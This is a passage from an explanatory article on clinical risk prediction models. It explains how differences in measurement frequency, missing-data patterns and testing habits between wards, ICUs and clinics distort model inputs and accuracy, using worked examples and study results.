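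Infrequent measurement affects slopes more, because a slope needs at least two readings and a six-hour window contains only one if the ward measures every six hours. If the software calculates the slope after carrying values forward, it gets zero, the same result as for a stable patient. A longer window gives a usable but imprecise slope. Suppose random variation gives each pulse reading a standard deviation of five beats per minute. Over 12 hours, two readings taken six hours apart give a slope with a standard error of about 1.2 beats per minute per hour. Twelve hourly readings reduce the standard error to 0.4. A true rise of one beat per minute every hour would usually show up in the hourly data, but not in the six-hourly data.

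### Why the highest heart rate depends on the number of readings

Minimum and maximum values also differ between settings, even when no bin is empty and no value is old, because they depend on the number of readings. If a stable patient's heart rate readings are independent and each has a chance p of falling below some value, the chance that all n readings fall below it is pⁿ. This shrinks as n grows, so patients measured more often tend to have a higher maximum and, by the same reasoning, a lower minimum.

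| Readings in 24 hours | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected highest heart rate | Chance of at least one reading above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 86 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 90 | 9% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 93 | 13% |
| 24 | 1.95 | 99 | 42% |

The same patient would have a "highest heart rate in 24 hours" of about 90 on a ward with four readings and 99 in an ICU with hourly charting. The lowest value would be about 70 on the ward and 61 in the ICU. A model trained on ICU data that associates a higher maximum with higher risk will tend to underestimate risk on the ward, and one trained on ward data will tend to overestimate it in the ICU. The mean is 80 in both settings, although four readings estimate it less precisely.

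Real readings taken close together resemble each other, which narrows the difference. A loose sensor can widen it by setting the maximum in the eICU monitor data, which nobody checks before storage. Calculating summaries over the whole stay so far, as Yèche and colleagues do, also widens it, because the maximum can then rise but never fall.

Such summaries, including minimum and maximum values, improve some predictions but not others. In HiRID, adding them to a gradient-boosted tree model raised the AUPRC for death in the ICU, predicted at 24 hours, from 0.546 to 0.626. For circulatory failure within the next 12 hours, the AUPRC was almost unchanged (0.389 without them and 0.388 with them).

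### Readings during an eight-hour deterioration

Measurement frequency also limits how much of a deterioration a model can detect. Suppose a patient starts to worsen at a random moment, keeps worsening for eight hours, and then needs intensive care.

| | Every six hours | Every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Readings during the deterioration | One (two-thirds of the time) or two (one-third) | Eight |
| Average wait for the first reading | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
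| Longest wait for the first reading | 6 hours | 1 hour |

When a patient deteriorates over eight hours on a ward that takes readings every six hours, a model that needs two abnormal readings in a row could warn staff in only a third of cases, and only in the last two hours. On a ward that takes readings every 12 hours, a third of such deteriorations would pass without any reading. The risk is worst at night because, if the evening round ends at 21:00 and the morning round starts at 05:00, a deterioration that begins just after the evening round can go entirely unrecorded.

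Nurses measure patients more often than a fixed schedule suggests once a reading worries them. If the first reading is abnormal and they switch to hourly checks, the six-hourly ward gets an average of 5.5 readings instead of 1.3. The model still gets no new data until that first reading, and the extra readings reflect the nurse's concern. Whether a model should use measurement frequency as a predictor is a question about the pattern of testing.

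Even ICU charting can miss shorter episodes. Shah, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions*, studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Reducing their blood pressure data from one value every five seconds to one every 15 minutes cut the number of low-pressure episodes detected by 73%, from 13,936 to 3,803. Much of this drop comes from the counting method, which divided time into three-minute windows. With one value every 15 minutes, only one window in five contains a reading.

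Comparing proportions is more informative. High blood pressure made up a median of 2.2% of the continuous data but 4.4% of the values in the health record, where the median interval between values was 30 minutes. The researchers suspect that staff chart more often during long unstable periods. If so, even an average of charted values can be misleading, because the readings cluster when the patient is unwell.

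### Ways to make the inputs comparable

Matching time windows means choosing windows long enough to contain a reading in both settings and keeping one reading from each, such as the last. Equal length alone is not enough, as the heart rate example showed with 24-hour windows in both settings. On a ward that takes readings every six hours, the windows must be at least six hours long, and longer at night. The drawback is mainly in the ICU, where the model would miss changes that staff could act on within minutes.

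Another option, which keeps all the data, is to give the model the age of each value so that it can rely less on a pulse from seven hours ago than on one from ten minutes ago. The training data must then include ward patients. An ICU with hourly charting produces few seven-hour-old values, so a model trained only there can't learn how much to discount them. The age of a value also depends on how worried staff were, so the model may learn a hospital's measurement habits along with the patient's condition.

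Developers can also thin ICU data to ward frequency, for example by keeping one hourly reading in every six, and then train or test the model on what remains. Because the patients and outcomes stay the same, any fall in accuracy is due to the lost readings. The thinned data should contain single readings, because a six-hour average is smoother than anything a ward nurse records. They should also follow ward routines, with a gap at night and extra readings after an abnormal one. Even carefully thinned data still come from ICU patients, not ward patients. Experiments that remove ICU measurements are discussed in the section on the pattern of testing, because they are relevant to that too.

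Coarser data do not always reduce accuracy. Yèche and colleagues lengthened their time bins from five minutes to an hour while still predicting every hour. Two of their four deep-learning designs performed almost the same, one improved and one got worse. An hour is still far shorter than the interval between ward measurements, so this test is weak evidence about six-hourly data. Software can fill a ward record with hourly estimates, but it can't recover what happened between rounds.

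### Wearable monitors on wards

Wearable monitors let some wards measure patients almost as often as ICUs do. On the Dutch surgical ward, Leenen and colleagues gave 56 patients a chest patch that sent heart rate and breathing rate every minute, or 1,440 times a day instead of once. Staff still measured blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level by hand, so a ward with such patches has minute-by-minute readings of some vital signs and far less frequent readings of others, even for the same patient.

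Continuous monitoring finds many abnormalities that periodic checks miss. *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* (2025) cites studies in which checks every four to eight hours missed more than 80% of episodes of low oxygen or low blood pressure. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearables outside the ICU. In one study, continuous monitoring found an oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of patients after abdominal surgery, while routine observations found it in 16%. Some of that difference is the minimum-value effect again, because almost anyone will cross a fixed limit over thousands of readings. But chance is a poor explanation for the 52% of patients whose saturation stayed below 85% for more than ten minutes.

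*Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (2025) suggests that alarm limits designed for occasional checks may suit continuous data badly. Some systems sound an alarm only if an abnormality lasts for a set time, such as 14 minutes. This prevents alarms caused by brief fluctuations but not those caused by equipment faults. In one study that Dong and Yang describe, 878 of 972 alerts were technical. Reviewers judged 33 of the 94 alerts about the patient's condition to be true. Artefacts affected 51% of the breathing-rate data and 19% of the heart-rate data, so a monitor that takes a reading every minute may not produce a usable value each time.

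The evidence that continuous monitoring benefits patients is mixed. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial in 798 ward patients recovering from surgery. When nurses could see the continuous data and receive alerts, patients spent about 30 fewer minutes with oxygen saturation below 90% over 48 hours. The time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not fall significantly, and the trial was too small to measure complications.

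*Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (Rowland, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect from 7,971 admissions to one US hospital. Among matched patients, the odds of death or transfer to the ICU were 2.79 times as high with checks every four to eight hours as with continuous monitoring. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, and the researchers could not match them on diagnosis. Patients also needed at least 12 hours of continuous monitoring to count in that group, which tends to exclude those who went to the ICU soon after reaching the ward. The trial is stronger evidence, and it supports a benefit only for oxygen levels.

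A wearable affects a prediction model's inputs only if its data reach the health record. At the hospital that Rowland and colleagues studied, nurses copied some values into the record by hand and the manufacturer's server later deleted the rest, so a model running on the record would still have had measurements only at the usual ward frequency. On the Dutch ward, the wearable's measurements did reach the record. In a hospital with that kind of connection, a model's "highest heart rate in 24 hours" will rise when the devices go live, even if the patients are no sicker.

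## Missing values and what they mean in each setting

Even a long look-back window may contain no value for one of a model's predictors. Usually nobody ordered the test, the result has not come back yet, or another organisation holds it. These gaps can look the same in the data but have different implications for the patient's risk.

Sisk and colleagues distinguish a test that nobody ordered from missing data in the ordinary sense, because nobody ever intended to collect the value.

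A missing value is riskier to misread when the test result is still pending. *Mind the Gap*, an article on wearable lactate monitors, lists the steps on a ward: someone orders the test, finds a colleague to draw blood, sends the sample to the laboratory and waits for the result, which can take several hours. Meanwhile, the model has no lactate value for a patient a doctor is already worried about. Research data can hide this delay. If a database records each result under the time of the blood draw, a model tested on it will use results hours before they would be available in live use.

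Values recorded elsewhere are a particular problem in clinics. Herrett and colleagues explain that UK general practices must enter hospital information by hand, so details of admissions may be incomplete. Researchers also have to assume that a patient without a diagnosis code does not have the disease, so they count a patient whose heart attack appears only in hospital records as never having had one.

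### Three types of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what the reason for the gap depends on:

- Values are missing completely at random if the reason has nothing to do with the patient. For example, a laboratory analyser breaks down and ruins an afternoon's samples.
- Values are missing at random if the reason depends only on information in the record. For example, a practice tests cholesterol more often in older patients but doesn't otherwise choose among them. Patients of the same age then have similar cholesterol whether or not anyone measured it.
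- Values are missing not at random if the reason depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. For example, a ward doctor orders a lactate test because a patient's skin looks mottled, but doesn't note the skin. Untested patients then tend to have lower lactate than tested patients with the same vital signs.

Analysts can use the data to rule out "missing completely at random", but they can't distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random" without the missing values. Petersen, Welch and colleagues (2019), in *Health indicator recording in UK primary care electronic health records*, found that age, sex, deprivation and chronic disease predicted both a patient's weight and whether the practice had recorded it, so weight was unlikely to be missing completely at random. They thought "missing at random" was most plausible in the first year after a patient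 joined a practice, when many practices offer a general health check. After that, staff recorded weight mainly to monitor patients' health.

Informative presence means that whether a value was recorded carries information about the patient's risk. It usually makes values missing not at random, which is a problem for a researcher estimating the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. A prediction model can benefit from it, provided that a missing value means the same thing wherever the model is used.

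### The same gap in a clinic, a ward and an ICU

If a clinic patient has no cholesterol result, the doctor probably thought the risk of heart disease was low. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, argues that such a patient probably has a better outlook than one who was tested, whatever the result. If a ward patient has no lactate result, staff probably did not suspect sepsis. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, note that ward clinicians tend to order lactate only for patients who are deteriorating. In an ICU that measures lactate routinely, a missing result may mean only that a sample clotted.

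Recording rates depend on which patients the researchers count and over what period. The general practice figures below come from Petersen and colleagues. The hospital figure comes from *Early warning systems for identifying severe maternal outcomes*, an analysis of a World Health Organization study. The three ICU studies are, in order, *Even Mild Hyperlactatemia Is Associated with Increased Mortality in Critically Ill Patients*, *Serial evaluation of the serum lactate level with the SOFA score* and *First-day lactate trajectories and subsequent in-hospital mortality in cardiogenic shock*.

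| Measurement | Patients counted | Time window | Share with a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, general practice | 3,583,437 UK adults registered in 2010 | Calendar year 2010 | 31% |
| Weight, general practice | UK adults who joined a practice in 2000, 2005 or 2010 | First year after joining | About 60% |
| Weight, general practice | The same adults | Each later year | 10–20% |
| Cholesterol, general practice | UK adults who joined a practice in 2010 | All follow-up, six years at most | Under 50% |
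| Lactate, hospital | Over 2,000 women with an infection during or after pregnancy | Day before to day after joining the study | 6.6% |
| Lactate, ICU | 10,791 patients admitted to intensive care | First 24 hours | 42.1% |
| Lactate, ICU | 1,187 patients with sepsis who entered the ICU early | First ICU day | 98.4% |
| Lactate, ICU | Patients with cardiogenic shock (a failing heart) and repeated lactate tests | Hours 0–6 | 91% |
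| Lactate, ICU | The same patients | Hours 18–24 | 62% |

The hospital figure is only a rough guide to general wards, since it covers maternity patients, some of them in intensive care. The two highest ICU figures are for patients whose condition calls for lactate tests, and both studies left out patients with too few results. Of the unselected ICU patients, fewer than half had a lactate result within 24 hours. In an ICU like that, staff were still choosing whom to test, so a deployer can't assume that every ICU patient is tested, and a missing lactate could still be a sign of lower risk.

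Wards also differ from one another in which values are missing. Churpek and colleagues tested their deterioration model, eCARTv5, in three US health systems. White blood cell counts by type were missing more often in one system, mental status assessments in another, and trends in breathing rate in the third.

### What happens when a ward model moves to an ICU

An invented example isolates the error. A ward model predicts death in hospital from a single input, whether the record contains a lactate result.

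| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, lactate recorded | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Ward, lactate missing | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| ICU, lactate recorded | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| ICU, lactate missing | 200 | 30 | 15% |

On the ward, the model correctly learns to predict a 15% risk of death for patients with a lactate result and 1% for those without. In this ICU, lactate is missing only because samples were lost, so a missing result is unrelated to risk. The ward model still predicts a 1% risk for the 200 ICU patients without a result, or two deaths, but 30 die. Its AUROC falls from 0.77 on the ward to 0.50 in the ICU.

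Raising every prediction by the same proportion would not fix this. The model predicts 122 deaths in the ICU and 150 occur, so multiplying every risk by 1.23 would correct the total. But the predicted risk would then be 18% for patients with a lactate result, which is too high, and 1.2% for patients without one, which is still far too low.

A real model has other inputs, such as blood pressure, that would offset part of the error. Before running any model, a deployer can check for the problem by making this table for each important input in both settings. If patients without a result have a much lower outcome rate than patients with one in only one setting, a model that uses that difference is likely to make this kind of error.

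### Which methods work for one live patient

Researchers can fill in missing values using a whole dataset, including patients' outcomes. Some common methods for doing this can't be used in live software, which has only the current patient's data and runs before the outcome is known.

| Method | What it does with a gap | Can it run for one live patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | Leaves out every patient with a gap | No, a patient with a gap gets no prediction |
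| Mean or normal-value filling | Inserts a fixed value | Yes, with the value stored from development |
| Regression imputation | Estimates the value from the patient's other data | Yes, with the stored equations |
| Multiple imputation | Draws several plausible values and combines the results | Only if the imputation leaves out the outcome and the software stores the imputation models |
| Missing indicator | Adds an input that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if not, usually alongside a filled-in value | Yes |
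| Pattern sub-models | Uses a separate model for each combination of available inputs | Yes, if the developers built one for that combination |
| Tree models that accept gaps | Sends patients with a gap down a branch chosen during training | Yes |

A score can treat missing values as normal without anyone planning it. *Evaluation of the Initial General Ward Early Warning Score and ICU Admission* describes a ward score that adds two to four points for a lactate of 2 mmol/L or more. A patient with no lactate result gets no extra points, just like a patient with a normal one. This is reasonable when staff test everyone they are worried about, but it gives false reassurance when a result is pending.

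Multiple imputation is the standard method for handling missing values when estimating the effect of a risk factor without bias. Statisticians include the outcome when they impute them, because leaving it out distorts the relationship between the predictor and the outcome. A deployed model can't use this version because the outcome isn't yet known when it makes a prediction.

Pattern sub-models need no imputation, but their number doubles with each additional input that can be missing. With 20 such inputs there are over a million combinations, most with too few patients to train a model.

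Missing-value indicators and tree models are easy to run live, but they are also the methods most likely to learn what a missing value means at a particular site. For example, eCARTv5 uses gradient-boosted trees with 97 inputs. It carries most old values forward but treats lactate and blood gas results as missing after 24 hours, partly because they change quickly. Its AUROC was 0.81 in the health system with the most gaps in breathing-rate trends, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 in the other two. The gaps may have contributed to the lower AUROC, because the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours was the model's most important input. However, two simpler scores also did worst in that system, so its patients' outcomes may just have been harder to predict.

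### Matching the method at every stage

Developers often handle missing values one way when they build a model, another when they test it and a third when it goes live. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues simulated the consequences in 3,072 scenarios, each repeated 100 times (*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, 2025). Every repetition had 50,000 patients for development and 50,000 for validation, and 20% of them had the outcome. The model had two inputs, one of which was missing in 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The type of missingness could differ between the development and validation datasets.

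The right way to handle missing values depended on whether the deployed software would accept them. If it required every input, multiple imputation that included the outcome worked well for both development and validation, as long as values were missing completely at random or at random. Developing the model with mean or regression imputation made its calibration worse. When values were missing not at random, none of the methods fully preserved calibration.

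If the deployed software accepted missing values, the safest choice was to handle them the same way in development, validation and use. Validating a model with multiple imputation and then deploying it with mean imputation, a common combination, gave a biased estimate of its accuracy in use. The researchers say QRISK's developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, whereas the live calculator fills in average values. For software that accepts missing values, they recommend regression imputation or pattern sub-models, because both are easy to run for new patients.

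They also applied the methods to 6,600 patients who had lung surgery, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Most combinations made little difference, although mean filling was generally biased unless the developers had also used it. Every variable with more than 20% of its values missing had been removed before the researchers received the data, which probably made the methods look more alike than they would in routine records.

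Part of the main result is true by definition. The researchers treated accuracy under the live software's method of filling in missing values as the correct answer, so validating with that method could not show any bias. Validating with other methods often did show bias, and this is the informative finding. The simulation also kept the patients and the proportion of missing values the same in both datasets, so it did not test a move from a ward to an ICU. The practical lesson for deployers is to fill in missing values during testing exactly as the live software will, even if the developers used a different method.

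### When staff learn what the model uses

Using a model can also change which values are missing. Groenwold gives the example of a heart risk model that treats a missing cholesterol result as a good sign. Once doctors learn that cholesterol matters to the prediction, they may start testing patients they would not have tested before. A missing result then no longer reflects the same judgement, and the model's predictions get worse.

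He illustrated this with 20,000 simulated patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. One predictor was missing in about half of them, mostly those at low risk. He built a model that replaced missing values with the mean and included an indicator for whether the value was missing, then applied it to new patients with different patterns of missingness.

| Predictor in the new patients | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
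|---|---|---|
| Missing for the same reasons | 0.70 | Close to 0 |
| Never missing | 0.66 | 10 percentage points too high |
| Missing in a random half | 0.54 | 4 percentage points too low |

With the original pattern of missing values, the model did better than one built and tested on complete data, which had an AUROC of 0.66, because the gaps were related to a second risk factor that was not in the data. When every patient had a value, the model ranked patients as well as the complete-data model did, but its predicted risks were much too high. It had learned its weights from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, and these patients were at higher risk than average.

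Multiple imputation gave an AUROC of 0.66 when a random half of the values were missing. This probably overstates how well it performs, because the imputation used the outcome.

Groenwold expects the problem to be worse for a paper score chart, which shows doctors the inputs, than for software that flags high-risk patients but hides the inputs. But hiding the inputs would also make it harder for staff to judge whether an alert is plausible. His simulation shows what would happen if testing habits changed, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

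### Missingness shift

Testing habits also change for reasons unrelated to any model. In 2004, the UK began paying general practices to meet quality targets that depended on recording health data. Petersen and colleagues found that recording then improved, particularly for patients with chronic diseases. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2023) introduced the term "missingness shift" for this kind of change, in which the patients and their risks stay the same but the reasons for gaps in the data change.

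Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, worked out when a shift in missingness matters. When a patient's value is missing, the best prediction is the average of the risks at each possible value, weighted by how likely that value is given the rest of the record and the fact that it is missing. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 20% with high lactate and 2% with normal lactate. At one hospital, doctors measure lactate in patients who look unwell, based on signs they don't record, and 5% of the untested patients have high lactate. The best prediction for an untested patient is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%.

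A second hospital has identical patients, 15% of whom have high lactate, but can't test for it. The best prediction for an untested patient is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.7%. A model from the first hospital would still predict 2.9%, although the link between lactate and death is the same in both hospitals.

If doctors at both hospitals had decided whom to test using only recorded facts, such as pulse and temperature, then tested and untested patients with the same pulse and temperature would be equally likely to have high lactate. Rockenschaub and colleagues call a change in testing under this condition an ignorable shift. They show that it leaves the best possible predictor unchanged, even if the predictor takes into account which values are missing. This result assumes that nothing else changes, so it does not cover a move from a ward to an ICU, where the patients differ too.

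They then trained models on 100,000 simulated records with 50 variables and half the values missing, and tested them on records with a quarter missing. Even when this shift in missingness was ignorable, some trained models lost accuracy. The largest losses came when missingness depended on the outcome. Before the shift, two methods that used the pattern of missing values did better than the true model with complete data, but afterwards they were often worse than predicting the average for everyone. Multiple imputation that used the outcome during training was among the least accurate methods before the shift but kept its accuracy afterwards.

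Keeping information about which values are missing may help a model that will move between settings. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on weekday ICU admissions, using laboratory tests from the first 24 hours of the stay to predict death, and tested them on weekend admissions. A model that also learned when staff ordered tests, and which of 21 tests they ordered, was more robust to the change than models that ignored this information. But weekdays and weekends in the same hospital's ICUs are far more alike than a ward and an ICU, so a missing test probably meant much the same on both. Removing the information is more defensible when its meaning is likely to change.

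*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) recommends that developers decide before designing a model whether it should use missingness as a predictor. They must weigh the information that missing values provide against the risk that it will become misleading if the pattern of missingness changes. The paper warns that developers can cause such a change themselves by filling in their training data with measurements that won't be available in live use. *MIRRAMS* (2025) instead simulates other patterns of missingness during training, but performance can suffer if these differ too much from the patterns at the new site.

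Corrections that work across a group of hospitals may also fail at individual ones. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied deaths among 106,488 ICU patients at 82 US hospitals. Their method lists the plausible outcomes for each patient (death, survival, both or neither) and aims to include the true outcome 90% of the time. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a chosen measurement. Across all test hospitals combined, the separate thresholds brought the worse-served group closer to the 90% target by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

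When each hospital was evaluated separately, the gain shrank for all three models, and for one it became a small loss that could have been due to chance. Much of the apparent gain for the other two had come from errors in opposite directions at different hospitals, which cancelled out in the combined data. More seriously, one model nearly met the 90% target overall, with lists that were correct for 89.5% of all patients, but its lists included death for only 16.1% of those who died.

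## Using the pattern of testing as a predictor

A record reflects staff decisions through the number of tests, the gaps between them and the time since the latest one, as well as through which results are missing. Sisk and colleagues use the term informative observation when the timing or frequency of a patient's measurements carries information about the patient's changing health. This link can be strong. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in class 4 of a standard fitness scale (severe, life-threatening disease) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

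Developers can use the number of tests, the gaps between them and their timing as model inputs. These inputs often improve accuracy where the model is built, because staff test more when they are worried about a patient, and their worry is often justified. But the inputs reflect staff behaviour, which may differ in another hospital or care setting.

### When the timing predicts better than the result

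The best-known evidence comes from Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*. They used the records of 669,452 outpatients, emergency patients and inpatients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they examined whether having had the test, whatever the result, was associated with survival three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. They found an association for 233 tests. Of these, 211 were associated with lower survival and 22 with higher survival, including cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

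The researchers then compared test results with test timing as predictors. For each patient and test, they picked one result at random and found the previous result of the same test. One model used the two results, and another used the hour and day of the orders and the time between them. Adding results or timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those (68%).

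For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for patients with a high count at 4 p.m. Most patients whom doctors see in the middle of the night are sick, so a normal result at that hour still comes from someone who needed a test. The interval between tests showed a similar pattern. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count taken less than a day after their previous one, and 95.3% for patients with a high count taken at least a year after.

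These models were deliberately simple, each using one type of test, so they don't show that timing would predict survival better than a full set of results. Early-morning tests were also more likely to come from inpatients, which explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. A model used only on a ward can't benefit from distinguishing inpatients from outpatients. The timing of a 4 a.m. test would also reveal very little at a hospital that draws every inpatient's blood before dawn. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such variables might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

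### What the pattern adds and what can go wrong

A reason to use the pattern of testing is that it captures a clinician's judgement, which often appears nowhere else in the record. Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on methods for using such information and concluded that prediction researchers should treat it as an opportunity rather than a nuisance.

Adding the pattern of testing can improve a model only slightly when it already has good clinical data. In 45,805 MIMIC-IV hospital admissions, a model based on the pattern of test orders predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.905. The AUROC was 0.932 for a model based on laboratory results and vital signs, and 0.934 for a model that used both. Adding the pattern to the clinical data raised the AUROC by 0.006 for acute kidney injury, by 0.002 for sepsis and not at all for readmission. Some of the pattern's apparent value may also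 be circular. Researchers usually identify kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, so they are more likely to find it in patients whose creatinine staff measured repeatedly.

In a hypothetical ward model, each extra set of vital signs recorded in 24 hours multiplies the predicted odds of death by 1.2, and a typical patient with four sets has a predicted risk of 2%. If the hospital runs the model in an ICU that charts vital signs every hour, a patient with the same readings has 24 sets. The 20 extra sets multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which raises the predicted risk to 44%. If every ICU patient had exactly 24 sets, the ranking of patients would be unaffected and recalibration could correct the risks. If the number also varied with staffing or the nurses' habits, the ranking would become less accurate too.

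An ICU model used on a ward would make the opposite error. Almost every ward patient would have fewer measurements than any patient in the training data, and the model would tend to predict lower risk as a result.

When a model updates its predictions, its own alerts can also affect later scores. Suppose a high score prompts a nurse to check a patient every hour instead of every six hours. The number of readings in the past six hours rises from one to six, and the score rises again although the patient is no worse. Sisk and colleagues describe this feedback loop and suggest that developers explicitly model the effect of earlier predictions. They also argue that a simple count for the whole stay can hide a sudden increase in monitoring.

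Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, point out that systematic differences in measurement between demographic groups can reflect implicit bias among staff rather than illness. A model that uses the pattern of testing could then predict a lower risk for patients who received less attention than they needed.

### Two ICUs and a ward

Researchers compared the two kinds of input directly in Boston and Memphis. They predicted when a patient would first receive a vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. Their three groups of patients included two ICUs and a general ward:

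| | Memphis ward | Memphis ICU | Boston ICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 59,750 | 2,137 | 12,999 |
| Received a vasopressor | 0.9% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Lactate measured in the first 24 hours | 1% | 11% | 66% |

The two ICUs gave vasopressors to similar proportions of patients, but lactate testing was six times as common in Boston. An input such as "lactate measured in the past eight hours" would therefore be true for a much larger group of patients in Boston than in the other ICU, where it would apply to only a small minority.

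The researchers built a separate logistic regression for each group and each horizon from one to 12 hours ahead. One version used age and the latest value of each of 30 vital signs and laboratory tests. A second used only 35 yes-or-no inputs for whether staff had taken a given measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at all. A third used both sets of inputs.

When models were tested on the patients used to build them, those with both clinical values and yes-or-no inputs always did best, but this kind of test favors larger models. In other settings, the result depended on how similar the setting was to the one where the model was built. Adding the yes-or-no inputs to the clinical values raised the AUROC in 21 of 24 comparisons when models moved between the Memphis ICU and the Memphis ward, but in only two of 24 when they moved from Boston to Memphis. The Boston models that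 used only the yes-or-no inputs often predicted no better than chance in Memphis.

The researchers also tested a fourth version, which they trained on both kinds of input before discarding the yes-or-no part to make predictions at the other site. For models built in Boston and tested in Memphis, this version consistently beat the full model and often beat the one trained on clinical values alone. The results were less clear for models built in Memphis, and the full version usually did best. The researchers added this analysis after seeing their first results, so it needs confirmation elsewhere.

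The method could plausibly work by separating a test's result from the decision to order it. Because the software replaced missing values with normal ones, the weight for lactate in a model without the yes-or-no inputs has to reflect both how high the lactate is and the fact that a doctor ordered the test. If the model has a separate input for the order during training, that input can account for the doctor's decision, so the lactate weight depends more on the patient's condition. Consistent with this, the Boston model trained on clinical values alone learned an implausible relationship between average blood pressure and risk, but with the extra inputs it learned that low pressure means higher risk.

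A developer can easily remove inputs from a regression after training because each one contributes separately to the score, but doing so shifts the predicted risks, which then need recalibration. In a tree model the inputs interact, so a developer can't remove some of them this way.

### Latest values, trajectories and testing patterns

A model can use a patient's history without using the testing pattern directly. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the two. The models ran 48 hours after a patient entered the ICU and predicted death in hospital, using three main sets of inputs that each included the one before:

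- R1 had 42 inputs, mostly the latest recorded values.
- R2 had 326. It added the patient's trajectory, such as trends, variability and how severe the abnormalities had been.
- R3 had 510. It added the testing pattern, meaning how often and when staff took measurements.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC databases, then tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital (in MIMIC-IV) and 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in eICU. The models tested on eICU used slightly fewer inputs because the databases did not record every input in a comparable way.

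The main measure was log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Each patient's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For a patient who dies, the loss is 0.22 if the predicted risk of death was 80% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Log loss is the average over all patients, and lower is better.

| Inputs | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | AUROC, eICU | Log loss, MIMIC-IV | Log loss, eICU |
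|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| R2: plus trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| R3: plus testing patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.279 | 0.295 |

Trajectories reduced log loss by about 5% in both places. R2 beat R1 in 91% of the 79 eICU hospitals that had enough patients and deaths for a separate comparison. The gain also appeared with three kinds of tree-based model, but not with penalized logistic regression, which got worse as the number of inputs grew. Developers who prefer a simple regression can't assume that hundreds of trajectory inputs will help.

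Testing patterns reduced log loss by a further 2% in MIMIC-IV. In eICU, they made results slightly worse on average, though the difference could have been due to chance. When Pike weighted hospitals equally, rather than patients, R3 was worse than R2, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. R3 beat R2 in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals and 48% of all hospitals, so a hospital could not have known in advance whether the extra inputs would help.

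Pike cites two other studies from 2026 that raise similar doubts. Yamamoto and colleagues compared MIMIC-IV and eICU and found that testing-pattern inputs made models that predict death from sepsis less transferable. Zou and colleagues found that such inputs added little beyond trajectories when predicting acute kidney injury in the ICU.

### Why training on many hospitals helped

Despite the earlier result in eICU, testing patterns there do carry some information about risk. When Pike trained new models on eICU patients and tested them in eICU hospitals left out of the training, R3's log loss was 0.004 lower than R2's. R3 kept its advantage when Pike tested the eICU models at the Boston hospital.

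The larger number of patients in eICU did not explain this result. When Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the original Boston set, R3 still beat R2 in Boston. Adding the MIMIC-IV patients nearly quadrupled the Boston training set but produced no clear benefit in eICU.

Pike suggests that variety in the training data matters more than size. In a single hospital, a model can lower its error by learning a local habit, such as an extra blood test that one team orders for its sickest patients. When the data come from about 200 hospitals, a habit found in only a few of them has little effect on the average error, so the model relies more on patterns that hold in most places. However, the two databases also differ in their patients, treatments and definitions, so the study could not isolate the effect of the number of hospitals. The eICU data also came only from ICUs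 in one country that shared a monitoring service, so training on them exposes a model to many ways of running an ICU but not to a ward or a clinic.

### Removing measurements on purpose

To see how far the models depended on the way staff measure patients, Pike deleted measurements from eICU records and recalculated every input.

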